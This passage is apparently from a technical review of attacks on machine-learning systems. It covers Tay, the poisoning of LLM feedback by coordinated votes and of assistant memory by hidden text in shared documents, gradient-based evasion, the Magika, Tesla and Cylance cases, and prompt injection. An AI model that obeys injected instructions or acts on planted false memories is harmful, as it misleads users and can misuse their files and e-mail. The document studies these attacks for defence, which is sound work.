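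In 2017 users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores to lower its ranking. Bursztein reports the ratings but not their effect on the ranking. With a plain average, an app with 10,000 ratings and a mean of 4.5 stars would fall to 3.3 after 5,000 one-star ratings. Customers angry about a bad update could leave the same ratings, so a store can't identify an attack from the ratings alone.

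### How much did Tay learn?

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Within a day it was posting racist messages and praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. Vassilev and colleagues call this the first real-world poisoning attack. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) gives a similar account, in which users' text went into the bot's language dictionary until racist material dominated its output.

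The public evidence for this is weaker than Tay's fame suggests. Many of the worst tweets were copies, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). When a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever came next, which requires no learning. Other tweets came without that command. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

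A blogger at Exploring Possibility Space (2016) read the 4chan threads and found that users had goaded Tay for hours, with no sign of a lasting effect, before one of them happened upon the repeat command. The blogger first wrote that Tay had absorbed the repeated phrases and reused them in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence for it. The Gervais reply seemed to the blogger like the ordinary clumsy output of a program that draws on a large body of text. However, the blogger had no access to Tay's code. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives the opposite account, in which users skewed Tay's data through the repeat command and Tay then used the language unprompted with innocent people.

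Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016). It did not disclose the flaw, though doing so could have settled the matter. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the public doesn't know whether programmers built in the repeat command or Tay learned it. If they built it in, much of the affair was the abuse of an ordinary software feature that Microsoft could have deleted.

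The same blogger quotes a forum comment that gives a better example of learned abuse, though it is only an anecdote. A developer's chatbot turned racist a day or two after launch, and the developer used the logs to trace the problem to one vitriolic user. The developer left the bot running to see whether it would recover. Months later it was much better but still lapsed occasionally.

### Upvoting a false fact

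Some developers of large language models train new versions on the upvotes and downvotes of ordinary users. Although users only judge answers that the model wrote, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a user to choose what the answer says. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and to reply, depending on the result, either that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species exists. The attacker then upvotes the first reply and downvotes the second. The coin flip is meant to make the model give each reply some of the time, because an attacker can't upvote a reply that the model never gives, and upvoting one that it always gives would change the parameters very little.

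The researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. On multiple-choice questions that did not mention a coin, the model picked the false claim about invented things like the wag 51% of the time, up from 5%. The figure was 65% when the attack prompt had also ended with the question "What is a Wag?". Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a provider relying on such a test would not have noticed the poisoning.

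The attack was far weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At this dose it went back to its original answer about the invented animal, and even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it made the false claim only 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to plant. After 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs switched off the check that a website is genuine. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew both ways of writing the code and only had to change which one it preferred, whereas it had to learn the wag from scratch.

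In a test with false financial headlines, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones produced a 73% success rate on multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without any poison. So the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for pretraining. The sender's score depends on the share instead, because every honest report affects the same score, whereas most honest votes on a chatbot concern other subjects and barely counteract the false claim.

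The researchers simulated all of this by assembling the feedback themselves and training open models on it. A commercial service may filter its votes in ways that outsiders can't test.

### Notes in an assistant's memory

An attacker can also influence an assistant's later answers without changing any parameters. Many assistants store notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style or a current project, and use them in later conversations. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes how companies try to add their own notes. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

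In 60 days of reviewing links in e-mail traffic, the researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including a security vendor, and anyone can get ready-made code for the buttons. The researchers counted attempts, and success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract because of a planted note is hypothetical. MITRE records a successful demonstration against ChatGPT. A researcher hid an instruction in the header of a shared document, in tiny text of the same colour as the background. When a user referred to the document, ChatGPT saved a list of false facts and drew on them in later chats.

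MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers both stored memories and earlier messages in the same conversation, so "poisoning" now refers to changes in a model's context as well as its parameters. Changed parameters affect everyone who uses the model, and nobody can find the false fact by reading through them. Memory poisoning is much easier to undo, at least for users who think to look, because a planted memory affects one user, who can read the note in the settings and delete it. Deleting the note doesn't remove the hidden instruction from the shared document, where it can plant the same note in other people's assistants.

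### The comparison with flooding

All these attackers use functions that the operator offers to everyone, but using such functions can still be an attack. In a denial-of-service attack, for example, someone sends a website so many requests that it can't answer its real visitors. Each request may be valid, and the server may handle every one correctly until it runs out of capacity. Security professionals still call this an attack. The Software Engineering Institute lists it with buffer overflows among the standard computing vulnerabilities, which it keeps separate from attacks on what an algorithm learns.

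So we can't conclude much from the fact that the system permits each input. Flooding is an attack because of the requests' combined effect and the purpose behind them, and the same is true of 69 false reports. Genuine visitors can also bring down a website, and genuine complaints can sharply lower an app's rating, but nobody calls either an attack.

Unlike a flooded server, which usually recovers when the traffic stops, a model keeps what it has learned until other training changes it. Operators also notice a flood at once because the site stops working, whereas a few hundred votes about wags cause no outage. Calling something an attack also leaves open whether the target has a vulnerability. Every server has a finite capacity, and it would be odd to report that alone as a vulnerability, but a server that crashes after a single request plainly has a flaw.

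### What the controls cost

To limit how much any one account contributes, Bursztein recommends capping the number of training examples per user, or giving less weight to each further report from the same source. Suppose 100 honest users each report once a day on a spammer's mail, while the spammer files 15 reports from each of ten accounts. The spammer then supplies 60% of the reports and outvotes them. If the filter counts only one report per account per day, the spammer's share drops to 9%, and the spammer would need more than 100 accounts to regain a majority. But spammers can buy accounts, and Bursztein writes that rate limits across the industry were a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. The cap also discards good information, since a careful user who reports 15 new scams in a day counts no more than someone who reports one. Giving less weight to new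 accounts similarly discounts reports from honest newcomers.

A smaller $r$ slows spammers and legitimate users equally. With $r = 0.001$, a spammer who writes all the reports needs 693 of them instead of 69. But if the filter has misjudged a newsletter that people want, its readers also need 693 reports to get it into the inbox. A spammer with 60% of the reports still succeeds after about 1,791 reports in all, because $r$ doesn't change the level at which the expected score settles.

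Kloft and Laskov considered a detector that stops learning when it raises too many false alarms. This works against an attacker who drags the centre away, because honest traffic then starts to fall outside the accepted region. But a redesigned website could also cause many false alarms, and the detector would stop learning just when it needed to adapt.

Delaying updates leaves time for checks. Bursztein suggests running the new version beside the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a curated set of attacks and normal content. While the update waits, users keep receiving new scams that others have already reported. The checks also cover only the cases that the curated set's makers thought to include.

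MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) listed several fixes for Tay that others had already proposed. Microsoft could have stopped the bot from learning from a single user, kept newly learned material out of its public posts, given it a list of terms to avoid, or had a person moderate it. The first two would have removed much of the quick adaptation that Microsoft was advertising. They also wouldn't have stopped tweets copied through "repeat after me" if that was a built-in command, but a word list or a moderator could have caught those too.

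When prevention fails, operators can restore a copy of the system saved before the attack, provided they know when the attack began. If they notice after two weeks, the rollback also erases what the system learned from honest inputs during that time, unless they kept the inputs and can retrain without the attacker's. Retraining the sender's score means replaying a short log, while retraining a language model means repeating a training run, and operators still have to work out which votes were dishonest.

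## How crafted inputs make a trained model err

Restoring an earlier copy of a model can undo poisoning, but it does nothing against evasion, because the attacker changes only the input. An input that causes an error once will usually cause it again until somebody retrains the model.

### The formal definition

Researchers usually define evasion as a search near an input that the model gets right. Write $x$ for that input, a list of numbers (its features), and $c_\phi(x)$ for the label that a model with parameters $\phi$ gives it. The attacker looks for an altered input $x'$, an adversarial example, such that

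$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c_\phi(x') \neq c_\phi(x)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance the attacker may move. The CERT Coordination Center used nearly the same definition in a March 2020 note on neural networks, but in its version the attacker can obtain any other label. Many attackers need less than that; a spammer, for example, only wants the label "not spam".

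The distance can be the largest change to any single feature, the number of features changed, or the ordinary straight-line distance. If the features are pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ limits the largest single change to 0.02, every pixel may shift by about five of the 255 brightness steps in a typical digital image, which most people would not notice.

The definition counts any change of label as a mistake, without referring to the correct label. This assumes that every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ should have the same label as $x$, which is a safe assumption for tiny changes to a photograph.

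### Many small changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds the results. Half the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01. A positive total means "stop sign", and one photograph of a stop sign scores +1.

An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2, from 1 to −1, so the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

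If each pixel instead moved by 0.02 in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as with the crafted change. So a developer who tests the classifier on noisy pictures learns very little about how it will perform against someone who knows the signs of the weights.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that if a linear model has $n$ features with weights of average size $m$, changing each feature by at most $\varepsilon$ can move the score by up to $\varepsilon m n$. This total grows with the number of features even when the limit on each change stays the same. Their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s made mistakes on 1.6% of ordinary images. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that favored the wrong digit, the error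 rate rose to 99%. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits.

They also argued that deep neural networks fail for the same reason, because their designers make them behave almost linearly to make them easier to train. That claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output bends more along the path to an adversarial example than along a random path. The arithmetic explains how small changes can be enough to cause an error, but it doesn't fully explain what happens in a deep network.

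### Following the gradient

In the stop-sign classifier, the attacker can read the harmful direction from the weights. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the attacker has to calculate the direction. The attacker does this by reversing gradient descent, holding the parameters fixed and changing the input to raise the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, is

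$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y, f_\phi(x))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how the loss responds to a small change in each feature. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and every feature then moves by the full $\varepsilon$. For the stop-sign classifier, this gives the change described above. In the best-known example, an image classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after each pixel was changed by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

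One large step can miss in a deep network, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore used many small steps, a method known as projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y, f_\phi(x^{t}))\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back within the permitted distance of the original. For example, if a pixel starts at brightness 0.50, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, four upward steps bring it to 0.52. A fifth would take it to 0.525, so the projection puts it back at 0.52. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel moves back down.

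Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around individual images. The searches ended at many altered images that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than this method. There could still be a rare input with a much higher loss that the searches missed.

### What the attacker can see

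Computing these gradients requires the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that an attacker has them, one researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst case.

An attacker who can only send inputs and read the scores can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. Changing each pixel of a 10,000-pixel image separately would take 10,000 queries for a single estimate. More efficient methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for the whole attack, according to Vassilev and colleagues. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and gradually make it more like the input they want misclassified, keeping only the changes that preserve the wrong label.

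The attacker may not need to query the target to craft the input. In a transfer attack, they train a substitute model on similar data, craft an input that fools the substitute, and then try it on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) compared full access with transfer on Magika, a model Gmail was using to identify attachments' file types and send each file to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran it with the same parameters, so anyone could have had full access. With that access, the researchers could make Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats by changing at most 13 bytes, a little under 1% of the 1,536 bytes it reads from each file. The changed files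 still worked.

Attacks crafted on a single substitute were much weaker, succeeding 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. But when the researchers crafted each attack against several substitutes at once, the success rate approached that of full access. Keeping the parameters secret therefore doesn't prevent the attack, but it does force the attacker to collect training files and train their own models.

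These figures count an attack as successful if the model assigns the wrong file type, which is only part of getting malware past Gmail. The team also tested the whole system by emailing one malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They also had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything ending in ".pdf" straight to its PDF scanner. Without the extension, a recipient's computer might not know how to open the file. Google has since changed the production model, and a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time against the new version.

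### What a distance limit leaves out

A limit on distance makes evasion easy to define and compute. The projection takes one line of arithmetic per feature, and researchers who agree on $\varepsilon$ can compare their models. For photographs, the limit also stands in for the requirement that a person would still give the altered picture the same label, which nobody can write as a formula. Mądry and colleagues chose the limit for this reason and called for better measures of similarity.

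The limit makes little sense for spam. If a filter records each word as a one or a zero, no other message lies within 0.02 of the original, so the filter counts as perfectly secure by this definition. Yet a spammer can still lower a message's score by adding words, which make the message long and strange but leave its link working. If 200 harmless words each have a weight of −0.01, adding all of them lowers the score by 2 points, the same shift as in the stop-sign example.

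Attackers have even more freedom with malware because nobody looks at the bytes. Nasr and colleagues point out that a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is as useful to its author as one with ten, provided it still runs. They still counted the changed bytes as a rough measure of how hard the attack was. In an earlier talk, Carlini (2021) listed malware as an area where limits on the number of changes don't matter and attackers can hardly query the classifier.

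The limit can also allow changes that no attacker could make. Many sets of numbers close to a real record of network traffic describe impossible traffic, such as a connection with more packets than bytes. Vassilev and colleagues cite work on intrusion detection and phishing in which methods developed for images produced such impossible inputs.

A more faithful definition would replace the distance limit with the set of changes an attacker can make without defeating their purpose. A spammer must keep the message readable, and a malware author must keep the program running. But nobody can list all such changes, so a test covers only the ones its designers thought of. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the usual small-change test applies even to deployed systems in computer vision, where the test originated.

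### Stickers on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that a few small stickers on the ground led a Tesla into the lane for oncoming traffic. The car was running software version 2018.6.1 with Autosteer, its lane-keeping function, switched on. The stickers lay in an intersection, where the car detected them as a continuation of its right-hand lane marking and followed them across. The CERT Coordination Center describes the setting as a closed road course.

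The team also tried to make the car overlook a real lane marking. On the road, this worked only with patches they thought any driver would notice, and they concluded that the lane detection was robust in ordinary conditions. They suspected Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered markings. But a system that detects faint and broken markings may also treat a few stickers as a marking, and the team tried this next.

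In another test, Tencent Keen Security Lab targeted the automatic wipers, which a neural network switches on when the camera image looks wet. The lab had already broken into the car's computer through ordinary software flaws, so it could feed images directly to the network and read its rain score. A search found changes that were hard to see but raised one image's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204. This method couldn't be used on the road, where nobody can adjust every pixel that a camera records. The lab instead started the wipers by showing a specially generated pattern on a television screen.

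Tesla replied that the stickers were "not a real-world concern", since a driver can always override Autopilot and should be ready to do so. But it called the flaw used in the break-in a vulnerability and pointed out that it had already issued security updates in 2017 and 2018. Tesla's argument about the stickers depends on an attentive driver, so it wouldn't apply to a car that drives without one. The argument is also about the likely harm, not whether the car misread the road.

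### The Cylance bypass

Cylance, a BlackBerry subsidiary, sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that they could get most malware past it by adding certain text to the end of a file. The text did nothing when the program ran, but the model treated it as strong evidence that the file was harmless.

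The researchers had no inside help. The product was easy to download, and the project took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They reported success with all of the ten most common malware samples of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger set of 384. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Even at the lower rate, an attacker with a few different samples would probably get one through.

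BlackBerry (2019) replied within three days. It called the problem a vulnerability but denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The researchers, however, told SearchSecurity that they hadn't contacted the company before publishing because they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability".

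In early September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the testing firm SE Labs had tried the same technique and others on the updated product, which detected every modified sample. A day later, an update to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. The researchers had not been able to check the business edition, which SE Labs had tested, so both reports may be right.

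The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published text and make similar tricks harder to find. It didn't expect an easy solution to the wider problem, because the features that remained in the model almost certainly still gave an attacker enough to exploit. It inferred this from neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and noted that public evidence on files was lacking.

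### Copying Proofpoint's classifier

In 2019 researchers noticed that an e-mail filter sold by the security company Proofpoint wrote its scores into the headers, the technical lines that travel with each message. Anyone who collected enough messages therefore had a set of e-mails labelled by Proofpoint's model. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an attacker could train a "copy-cat" model on these scores and use it to work out what kind of message would score well.

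This was a transfer attack with an unusually good substitute model, because it was trained on the target's own output. It also shows that a modest leak can replace access to the parameters. Leaving the scores out of the headers would have stopped the leak, but it would not have changed how the target classified a well-crafted message.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) points out that customers commonly use the copied engine, a spam detector, with another scoring service. A message that does well with one engine might still fail the other. Vassilev and colleagues list the Proofpoint and Cylance cases as research demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

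### How often attackers use evasion

Attackers routinely evade learned systems, but they rarely seem to calculate gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers use simple tactics. In one case study, which Vassilev and colleagues summarise, they examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, all apparently made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. This doesn't show how common evasion is among phishing pages in general, because the sample excluded pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless.

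Fraudsters have used similarly direct methods against face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state agencies. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes. Federal prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get ID.me to accept fake driving licences, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

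Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to harm a production system, probably because some easier method usually works. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because a successful evasion looks like harmless input to the defender. But attackers do usually lack the access that the stronger methods require. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that researchers often assume attackers have information that they seldom have in practice, although each of the six kinds of attack it examined did apply to some real systems.

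Automation may reduce the work of finding evasions by trial and error. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes an attacker, linked to ransomware, who used AI agents to develop and test more than 70 evasion techniques against commercial security products. Those products, however, don't rely on learned models alone.

Few attackers use the strongest methods, so the rarity of such attacks is weak evidence of how well models would resist them. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that building models that are both accurate and resistant to evasion was still an open problem. Magika's developers had never presented it as robust to attack and had publicly invited people to send them adversarial examples.

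### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process as a single sequence of tokens. If a user asks an assistant to summarise an e-mail that contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages, the model may treat that instruction as a command from the user. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The hidden text in a shared document that planted false memories in ChatGPT worked the same way.

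Like evasion, prompt injection works through the input alone and leaves the parameters unchanged. The two also share some techniques. The method that Nasr and colleagues adapted to change bytes in a file was originally a way to find text that alters a language model's response when added to a user's request. But an injected instruction doesn't have to be a small change to anything, and plain English is often enough. The model can also interpret the e-mail correctly, with no wrong label, and still err by following an instruction from someone who had no right to give one.

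In that respect, prompt injection is closer to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless programmer builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a name. If the visitor types part of a command instead, the database carries it out. In both attacks, text that should have been data acts as an instruction.

The standard fix for SQL injection is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can mark which text comes from them and which comes from a web page, but treating the two differently is a learned behaviour, which a cleverly worded page may overcome. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel says that no reliable mechanism enforces such boundaries.

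The consequences of an injected instruction depend on what the model can do. A chatbot that follows one gives a bad answer, whereas an agent with access to files and e-mail can use them to carry it out. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands, meant as a safeguard, helped the attacker because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack needed.

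## Whether the exploited patterns are errors or real regularities in the data

To a person, the change that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon looks like faint noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attackers often alter patterns that really do predict the label, and that classifiers use these patterns because they improve accuracy. Researchers had often explained adversarial examples as an accident, caused by the huge number of dimensions in an image or by overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples that do not recur in new data. If that were the whole explanation, better training might eventually get rid of them.

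### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x)\,y\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the data come from. A useful feature is robust if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change $\delta$ to every input:

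$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; f(x+\delta)\,y\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It helps on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse what it indicates.

The score of the stop-sign classifier with 10,000 pixels is a feature of this kind. Suppose half the photographs in a set show stop signs. The score is +1 for 95% of these and −1 for the other 5%, and the percentages are reversed for photographs of other signs. Its usefulness is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. But an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.02 can shift the score by 2, which lowers its usefulness to −1.1. Another feature, which measures the sign's eight-sided outline, might match the label on only 90% of photographs, for a usefulness of 0.8. If the same pixel changes can shift this feature by no more than 0.1, its usefulness under attack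 is still at least 0.7.

The ordinary training loss depends on how well a feature predicts the label, not on how easily someone could reverse it. Training therefore gives weight to both features, possibly more to the fragile one.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real classifiers use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then used the classifier's gradients to alter each training image very slightly until the classifier put it in a different class, and they relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting pictures would look wrongly labelled, such as an obvious dog with the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

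They chose the new labels in two ways. In one version, they gave each image a random label. In the other, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled "frog" and every frog "horse". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of animals.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
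|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifier must have learned something from the altered images that also occurs in normal pictures of the same class, because it did better than the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had only hit blind spots peculiar to the first classifier, the new one might have learned to connect some meaningless speckle with the label "frog". Normal pictures of frogs don't contain that speckle, so it would have done no better than guessing.

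The permuted version is a harder test because a classifier that learned from the visible animals would label normal dog images as frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier still got 43.7% right.

The version with permuted labels also rules out an objection to the one with random labels. Altering an image can push even a robust feature slightly towards the new label, and when labels are random, nothing else in the data counteracts that faint signal. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple linear classifier on only ten robust features. It correctly classified 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 images after training on the images with random labels, but 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on those with permuted labels. So robust features may account for part of the 63.3% accuracy obtained with random labels, but Goh found no sign that they contribute to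 the 43.7% obtained with permuted labels.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new classifier was just copying the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different architectures, so the new one can't be reproducing the old one's parameters. It could be copying the old one's features, but then it would classify normal images accurately only if those features predicted the images' labels, which is what the team had set out to show.

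Shared features would also explain why an attack crafted on one model often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with permuted labels. Attacks against the original classifier succeeded most often on the architectures that learned most from these images.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The experiment shows that standard attacks change predictive patterns, but other attacks might not. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built a method to avoid such patterns. It searches for an altered image $x'$ that fools one classifier $f$ while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still give the correct label. In symbols, the attacker minimises

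$$L(f, x', y_{\text{wrong}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right]$$

where the $f_i$ are the ten other classifiers. If all classifiers of this kind share the predictive features, the second term should keep the attacker from touching them.

With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, the method fooled its target 98.6% of the time, about as often as the standard attack. But when Nakkiran tried the images on a freshly trained classifier, only 0.8% got the intended wrong label, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. In a repeat of the experiment with permuted labels, a classifier trained on Nakkiran's images got 2.5% of normal images right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on standard attacks. The classifier trained on Nakkiran's images gave 75.9% of normal images the permuted label, because it had learned from the visible content instead of the pixel changes.

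In a second demonstration, Nakkiran produced adversarial examples using data that arguably contain no fragile patterns. The images were all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple rule based on brightness could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a neural network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

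So adversarial examples can come from either source. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They argued that fixing such bugs will not be enough, because an attacker can still use the predictive patterns. The "bugs" in this debate are also not programming errors, since the network that memorised wrong labels ran correct code and minimised its loss almost perfectly.

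Nakkiran also called the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that matches it on all data that actually occur but differs on nearby inputs. Under the definition, every distribution therefore has non-robust features, including that of the black and white squares. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definitions don't fully capture the intuitive idea. Their evidence is the experiment, which doesn't depend on the definition.

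Nakkiran pointed out that the same experiment also shows how to poison a model. If a model trained on altered images with permuted labels learns the right classes, then by symmetry, a model trained on altered images with correct labels learns the permuted ones. An attacker who could imperceptibly change every image in CIFAR-10, without changing any labels, could make the resulting classifier give the permuted label 43.7% of the time. Few attackers could change a whole training set, but the example shows that the same fragile patterns can be used for both evasion and poisoning.

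### How many attacks exploit bugs

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often an ordinary attack exploits a predictive pattern and how often it finds a blind spot, which neither side had done before. They call adversarial examples "adversarial bugs" if they work without adding or removing predictive features.

Their method assumes that models trained from different random starting points learn much the same features but have different blind spots. For each attacked model they trained four more with the same architecture and procedure. If an altered image also changes the answers of these four, the attacker has probably altered a feature that all the models use. If only the attacked model changes its answer, the attacker has probably found a bug. The measure is

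$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde{f}(x),\, \tilde{f}(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the average output of the four models and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between normal images of the two classes involved. If an attacker has turned a dog into a "frog", a value of 1 means that the four models' outputs differ as much as they would between a normal dog and a normal frog. A value near 0 means that their outputs have hardly changed.

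For an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the shares depended heavily on how far the attacker could change each pixel:

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with $JS_\Delta$ below 0.01 | Successful attacks with $JS_\Delta$ below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

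At the smallest limit, between a quarter and two thirds of the successful attacks were bugs, depending on the cut-off. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a continuous scale, so no cut-off is obviously right. At a limit of 8/255, almost none were bugs. Yet Nakkiran, using the same limit, searched for bugs and found one for nearly every image. The table therefore shows which weakness the standard attack tends to find, but it is weak evidence of how many bugs a model has.

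Crawford and colleagues found support for the distinction in a separate test, in which they randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured adversarial images. Images from the standard attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label. A predictive pattern apparently survives these changes about as well as the content of a normal photograph does, whereas a bug depends on the exact pixels.

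The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for parameters whose close neighbours also give a low loss. At a limit of 1/255, it reduced the share of attacks with a value below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change per pixel that an attacker needed to alter a shared feature stayed at about 0.013.

### What the fragile patterns consist of

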